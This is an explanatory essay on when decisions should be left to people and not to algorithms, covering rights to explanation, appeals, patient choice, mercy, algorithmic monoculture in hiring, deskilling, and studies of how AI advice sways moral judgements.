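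*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) discusses a complex, proprietary model that schools in Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poor teachers. Dismissed teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the decision. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations so that they can plan how to meet an institution's rules, contest mistakes and have a say in what the rules should be. She holds that, for these purposes, they mainly need to know the rules and the reasons for them, not the thoughts of whoever applied them. An institution can provide the rules and reasons for an algorithm's decisions too.

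One of her examples is an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned AUD 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would assume she had earned AUD 1,000 every fortnight, and could demand money back. Once the fruit picker knows the rule, she can show that the demand is wrong without learning anything else about the system.

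*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to be told the reasons for a decision about them. Huq also doubts that they have this right, and points out that courts often give no reason when they refuse to hear a case. He adds that some people may find it less humiliating to be judged by a machine than by a stranger who spends only a few minutes on them.

Huq also warns that letting people appeal to a human can add mistakes. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applications for housing aid, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, as do 200 of the rightly refused ones. If a reviewer decides 80 percent of the appeals in each group correctly, she corrects 32 mistakes and makes 40 new ones. The appeals add eight mistakes overall, but before counting the reviewer's pay, they still do more good than harm if leaving an eligible family without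 a home is more than 1.25 times as harmful as housing a family that doesn't qualify.

A person can sign a decision without having thought about the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits for a human referee to review and sign. The plan was meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A claimant would receive reasons signed by a referee who might have read very little of the evidence.

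### Choices that belong to one person

Some choices have value partly because of who makes them. In 1981 McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker asked 37 healthy volunteers to imagine having cancer of the larynx. Surgery offered a better chance of survival than radiation but would take away their normal speech. About a fifth would have chosen radiation. A system that advised surgery for everyone could be right about survival and still recommend the wrong treatment for those people.

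Even if a more sophisticated system could learn a patient's priorities and correctly predict her choice, she would not have made the choice herself, just as a friend who knows how she will vote can't cast her vote. She might also change her mind while thinking it over, and she would lose that chance if the hospital acted on the prediction first.

The case for relying on an AI's prediction is much stronger when the patient is unconscious. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) pooled 16 studies and found that relatives and other stand-ins correctly predicted which treatment a patient would want 68 percent of the time. If an AI system did clearly better, relying on relatives could mean giving a patient treatment she would have refused. Some patients might still prefer a husband or daughter to decide, even at the risk of a mistake, so doctors should ask them while they can answer.

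Mercy also depends on who shows it. When a judge gives a dying man a shorter sentence than he deserves, she chooses not to impose a punishment that the law allows. If software shortened every such sentence by a fixed amount, the shorter sentence would become the normal penalty. Nobody is entitled to mercy, so, as Huq argues, it can't support a right to a human decision. But a legal system can still leave room for it.

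The more serious problem is that judges may be merciful mainly to people who remind them of themselves. A court could limit the damage by letting judges reduce a recommended sentence but never increase it, and by publishing figures on who benefits.

### The same mistake everywhere

When employers judge separately, an applicant wrongly rejected by one may still be hired by another. If they all use the same system, one mistake can lead all of them to reject her. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that the employers can also be worse off, even when the shared system is more accurate than their own staff.

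In their model, two firms hire one person each. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own staff's ranking or buy one produced by an algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking.

Take an invented example with three candidates, worth $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000 a year to either firm. A firm's staff identify the correct order 40 percent of the time and otherwise rank the candidates at random. The algorithm identifies it 43 percent of the time and otherwise also ranks them at random. The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

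| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | $22,200 | $22,115 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $22,440 | $22,150 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, they get $22,150 each, less than the $22,200 they would each get if both relied on their staff. When the firms rank candidates separately, the second firm may recognise a strong candidate whom the first underrated. A shared ranking removes that chance, so the best candidate ends up without a job 19 percent of the time instead of 12 percent.

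The firms' loss here is tiny, and it disappears once the algorithm identifies the correct order more than 44 percent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the errors in the rankings, however accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. They don't show that real hiring systems have it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in its model of a hiring market, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Even when the overall loss is small, being rejected by every firm can be disastrous for an applicant.

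Employers could avoid all making the same mistakes by using different AI systems instead of people. This works only if the systems make different mistakes, and language models from different companies may still make many of the same ones.

### Can people supervise work they no longer do?

Somebody has to notice when a system starts to fail, and this takes skill that people may lose if they stop making the judgements themselves. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors can lose skill in this way, although it was not randomised. If so, an organisation that delegates every case because the system is more accurate may end up with nobody who can tell when it starts to fail.

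People can stay in practice by deciding a small share of the cases. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases a year, and its AI system gets 6 percent wrong while its officials get 10 percent wrong. Giving the officials a random 500 cases causes about 20 extra mistakes a year. If a faulty update raises the system's error rate to 16 percent, and skilled officials notice a month sooner than anyone else would have, they prevent about 80 mistakes. The practice therefore prevents as many mistakes as it causes if this happens once every four years. The people in those 500 cases face a higher risk of a mistake for everyone else's benefit, though choosing them at random at least gives everybody the same chance of being among them.

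People may need to do more than practise on a few cases where the standard is still developing. Judges refine the law by deciding new kinds of cases, and a system trained on old rulings may not produce the detailed new guidance that people need. Huq accepts that this may be a reason to leave some decisions to people, but thinks other institutions could also develop the rules.

### Which AI advisers people choose

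An AI system's advice may still influence a moral decision that people keep for themselves. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed people advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The advice swayed people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, but most said it had not affected their answers.

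Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied which advisers people prefer. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and Britain, then showed them eight dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a parent who valued family above achievement, the replies would be:

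- Keep the time, because being present is how you care for your children.
- Keep the time, because saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take the promotion, because the money will help you care for your children.

Participants most often chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of the option those values favoured. They picked it 40 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the adviser that matched both their values and the favoured option, and 29 percent for the one that matched only the option. They may have wanted a different view from someone who cared about the same things. But Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may already have agreed with the opposite recommendation.

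The participants then considered six new tasks, including replying to an apology and screening job candidates. They refused all three advisers 12 percent of the time when asked whom they would consult, but 38 percent of the time when asked whom they would allow to act for them. Among those who would let one act, no adviser was clearly more popular, so participants did not seem more willing to give that authority to an adviser who shared their values.

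Participants refused to let any adviser act in 37 percent of the choices about their own communications and 40 percent of those that mainly affected other people. So they were almost as willing to let an AI screen job candidates as to let it reply to an apology for them, although the candidates would have had no say. All these choices were hypothetical, and people might be more careful if an adviser could really send the message or reject the candidate.
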